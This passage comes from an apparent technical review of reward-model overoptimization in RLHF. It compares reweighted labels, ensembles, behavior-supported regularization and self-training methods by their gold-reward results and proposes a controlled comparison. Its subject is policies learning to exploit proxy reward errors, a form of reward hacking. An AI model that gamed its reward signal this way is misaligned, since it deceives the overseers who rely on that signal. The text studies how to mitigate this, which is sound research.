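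Fresh labels didn't restore gold reward in policies that were already overoptimized. In most experiments, Wolf and colleagues restarted from the original policy in every round. When they continued from the previous round's policy instead, average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, which they attribute to a loss of variety in the policy's responses. When they averaged the old and new policies' weights, gold reward recovered steadily on average, but not in the runs with the worst overoptimization. RLP also restarts from the original policy, whereas SAVE and R2M update the reward model while one policy keeps training. If that policy has already passed its gold peak, improving the reward model may not help it recover.

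The paper also describes a possible end point for repeated retraining, called a "performatively stable" reward model. Tuning a policy against such a model, labeling the policy's responses and retraining on them would produce the same reward model again. If the labels come from the gold model, stability means the reward model already fits the gold model's preferences on those responses as well as it can. Stability means much less when the reward model assigns the labels itself, because it can fit its own labels however wrong it is. So when a self-training loop stops changing the reward model, this is no evidence that overoptimization has stopped.

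### Old labels reweighted

The weights that Ackermann and colleagues give to the original labeled pairs come from an identity in statistics called importance weighting:

average of ℓ over pairs from π = average of w·ℓ over pairs from π₀

Here ℓ is the Bradley–Terry loss on a labeled pair, and w is how many times more likely the current policy π is than the starting policy π₀ to write both responses. Pollsters use similar weights when a survey reaches too few young people, counting each young respondent more heavily. The preference cancels out of the weight because people's choice between two responses doesn't depend on which policy wrote them. The method therefore needs no new labels or pseudo-labels.

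Reweighting can help even though it adds no information about preferences. The paper illustrates this with a toy problem in which the policy picks a point on a plane and the reward model is a neural network with only four hidden units. The network can't fit the whole reward surface, so the reweighting determines which part it fits well. Under ordinary PPO, the true reward rose and then fell. Retraining the reward model with reweighting after every 200,000 samples brought the policy close to the optimum in three rounds.

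Full weighting is impractical for a language model because a few pairs soon dominate. If the log probability ratio for each response follows a bell curve, then at a KL of K nats, M weighted pairs are equivalent to only about M·e^(−4K) equally weighted ones. The researchers' policies moved tens of nats, but their 278,496 pairs would shrink to about 93 at 2 nats and to fewer than two at 3 nats.

To avoid this, they flattened the weights. In the language experiments, they replaced w with

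(w / (0.9 + 0.1w))^0.001

This formula never raises a pair's weight above 1.0023, however much more likely the pair has become under the current policy. A pair that has become a trillion times less likely still keeps 97% of its original weight. The reweighting in these experiments was therefore very mild, and it's unclear how much of the improvement it caused.

The gold model was Skywork, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The researchers used its labels without adding noise, and also used it to evaluate each policy by comparing the policy's responses with reference responses. The table includes Ackermann and colleagues' reimplementation of the pseudo-label version of RLP.

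| Win rate, judged by the gold model | PPO | RLP | Reweighted, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 57.1% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 72.8% | 89.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 24.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 60.8% | 69.5% |

Reweighting beat PPO in all four settings. The first row averages three random seeds, and its gain of 10.7 points is almost six standard errors. The other rows are single runs. Larger Pythia policies also improved on the summaries, from 47.3% to 75.4% at 2.8 billion parameters and from 64.9% to 79.8% at 6.9 billion.

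Much of this gain probably came from a change to the KL penalty rather than from the weights. At each retraining, the researchers also changed the penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single-seed test on summaries, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, PPO with only this change won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%, so the new penalty alone produced about two-thirds of the improvement.

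The rest could come from the weights, or from switching to a newly trained reward model whose mistakes the policy hasn't yet learned to exploit. Retraining with equal weights would distinguish these explanations, but the paper's tables don't include that run.

Moving the reference point also weakens the penalty, so the researchers tried weaker penalties in ordinary PPO. This raised PPO's gold score, but it stayed below the full method's, both at its best and at a given KL. In their main summarization experiment, the two methods performed alike until the first retraining, after which PPO levelled off while the reweighted version kept improving. In a longer run, the gains had almost stopped by the fifth round. The method therefore reached a higher gold reward than PPO, but PPO showed no clear peak for it to delay.

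### RLP under a gold reward

The RLP column is unusual because it reports a test of a self-trained reward model against a gold model. RLP did worse than PPO in three of the four settings. On summaries with Pythia 1B, the difference is about one standard error because RLP's results varied widely between seeds, and the other three settings have one run each. The results don't support the advantage Lang and colleagues reported, but they don't establish that RLP is harmful either.

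The original test of RLP used noisy labels and allowed long answers, so RLP might have gained by averaging away random label errors or making answers longer, without delaying overoptimization. Ackermann and colleagues removed both possibilities by using clean labels and limiting AlpacaFarm answers to 106 tokens. They found no clear gain, as one would expect if those were the main reasons for RLP's original success.

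Other differences could also explain it. The researchers found no public code for RLP, so they implemented it from the description in the RLP paper, using smaller policies and slightly different settings. On summaries, they trained RLP for 200,000 samples and PPO for 300,000. They plot gold score against KL for their own method and its baselines on this task, so this is the closest available experiment to a gold-reward test of self-training, but they don't discuss where RLP's curve peaks.

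### Ensembles

Another approach is to keep the original labels and treat the scores more cautiously. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, with different random seeds, and tried three ways of combining their scores. The simplest averages the five scores. Worst-case optimization takes the lowest, and uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average.

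Suppose four reward models give response A a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 6, while all five give response B a score of 1.5. A has the higher average (2 versus 1.5), but B has the higher minimum (1.5 versus 1) and the higher average after subtracting half the variance (1.5 versus 0). Either of these cautious rules can therefore change which response best-of-N picks, without any new labels.

With 44-million-parameter proxies and clean labels, all three rules raised the final gold reward under best-of-N by up to about 30% over a single reward model. The gold-reward curve was higher, but there is little evidence on whether it peaked later, because the researchers found it hard to observe overoptimization with clean labels up to their limit of 12,500 samples.

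The result was clearer with 25% of the labels reversed. The average of the five models now overoptimized within the range tested, but neither cautious rule did, and the final gold reward was up to about 75% higher than with a single model. Under the cautious rules, the peak had either moved beyond 8.4 nats or disappeared. Self-training would have to produce this kind of result to show that it delays overoptimization.

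An ensemble is also a useful baseline for self-training experiments with noisy labels. Reward models trained with different seeds probably fit some of the wrong labels differently, so combining them can remove errors that a single model would make. Self-training may also correct random label errors. If it delayed the gold peak, researchers would need to compare it with an ensemble trained on the same labels to find out whether the policy samples had contributed anything.

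Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but didn't prevent it on their own. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with little loss of gold reward, and performance remained stable when the researchers extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a penalty of 0.2, which lowered gold reward substantially.

The individual reward models in the ensemble all had the same training data. The one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. The random seed alone can evidently change whether a downturn appears in the range tested, which is a reason for caution about before-and-after comparisons.

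### Keeping the policy near the training data

Ensembles can't detect a mistake that all their members share. In later gold-reward experiments, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that optimizing against ensembles of four reward models still led to overoptimization (*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*). Their own method is meant to keep the policy from writing responses unlike those in the reward model's training data.

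To recognize such responses, the method trains the reward model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in its training texts, as well as to score responses. A token counts as unsupported if the reward model gives it no probability after the preceding text. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, so a working version needs some cutoff. During PPO, the method assigns the lowest possible value to unsupported tokens and uses the ordinary values for the rest. Unlike a KL penalty, this lets the policy move far from its starting point as long as it stays within the range of the training texts.

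The gold model had 8 billion parameters, the proxies had 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion, and the policy had 7 billion. With the new method, gold reward kept rising throughout training for all three proxies, so no peak appeared in the range tested. Most of the other methods, including ordinary PPO, went past a peak. In a separate comparison, the new method also avoided overoptimization at larger KL than PPO with various KL penalties. The main experiments did not include reversed labels, so it's unclear whether the method would do as well with the noise that Coste and colleagues added.

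Dai and colleagues also measured how accurate a proxy is on unfamiliar text. They paired each response generated during tuning with the initial policy's response to the same prompt, then checked whether the proxy and the gold model scored the same one higher. The two models agreed 75.9% of the time when the tuning responses contained only supported tokens, but 58.1% of the time when they contained unsupported tokens.

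If this proxy labeled the second group itself, about 42 of every 100 pseudo-labels would be wrong. The labels would therefore be least reliable on the responses that self-training was supposed to teach the reward model about.

Dai and colleagues' method also discourages good responses that use unsupported tokens. It keeps the policy to responses on which the reward model is already reliable, whereas fresh labels can make the reward model reliable on new kinds of responses. The method doesn't change the proxy's scores, so the gold score under ordinary best-of-N with the same proxy would peak at the same N as before.

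### How self-training compares

| | Gold model | Proxy parameters | Optimizer and range | Effect on gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh gold labels | 7B, from AlpacaFarm | 70M and 160M | PPO, beyond 200 nats | Higher curve, no collapse, some overoptimization left |
| Reweighted labels | 8B, Skywork | 1B to 2.8B | PPO or GRPO, tens of nats | Higher level, no clear peak to delay |
| Cautious ensembles | 7B, from AlpacaFarm | 7M to 1.3B | Best-of-N to 8.4 nats, PPO to about 150 | Higher; with noisy labels, no peak in the best-of-N range |
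| Behavior-supported regularization | 8B, based on Llama 3 | 774M to 2.7B | PPO, one training run | No peak in the range tested |

Only fresh labels add information about gold reward. Reweighting uses the policies' own probabilities, ensembles use disagreement between reward models, and behavior-supported regularization uses the text of the training responses. Yet with two of these three methods, gold reward no longer peaked within the range tested. Self-training might therefore delay the peak without new labels, because a single reward model may make poor use of the labels it already has.

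Like these methods, self-training can change which responses optimization favors, but not always in the same direction. Cautious ensembles lower the scores of responses on which the reward models disagree, and behavior-supported regularization steers the policy away from unfamiliar text. Both make it harder for the policy to exploit a score that may be wrong. West-of-N and R2M train the reward model to prefer its own highest-scoring responses, which can push a mistakenly high score even higher. SAVE's loss lowers unusually high scores among the responses SAVE labels good, so SAVE is partly conservative, like the ensembles and regularization.

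We can't rank the improvements across these experiments by size. A percentage gain in gold reward depends on where the scale's zero is. Going from 0.4 to 0.7 is a gain of 75%, but adding 1 to every score makes the same improvement 21%. The gold models also differ in which responses they score highly, and a method may work better with proxies that are much smaller than the gold model.

The KL figures may not be comparable either. For PPO, Coste and colleagues estimated KL as half the average squared log probability ratio, which is accurate only when the two policies are close. If they applied this formula to whole responses and the log ratios were normally distributed, an estimate of 150 would mean a true KL of only about 16 nats. The error would be smaller if they summed per-token estimates. Wolf and colleagues took most of their settings from this experiment, so the same uncertainty may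 apply to their figure of 200.

A direct comparison would avoid these problems by using one gold model and one set of policy samples. Researchers could train one proxy on those samples with gold labels, another on the same samples with pseudo-labels, and a third on the original labels with a new random seed. The first proxy would show how much correctly labeled samples can help, and the third would show how much retraining alone helps. To count as evidence that self-training delays overoptimization, pseudo-labels would have to move the gold peak further than retraining does, across several seeds.

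This would take fairly little compute with the setup Wolf and colleagues used. Their four rounds took about 35 hours per seed on one A100 processor, plus 18 hours to score the results with the gold model. Three conditions with eight seeds each would take about 1,300 hours, less than twice what Coste and colleagues needed to generate and score their best-of-N samples.
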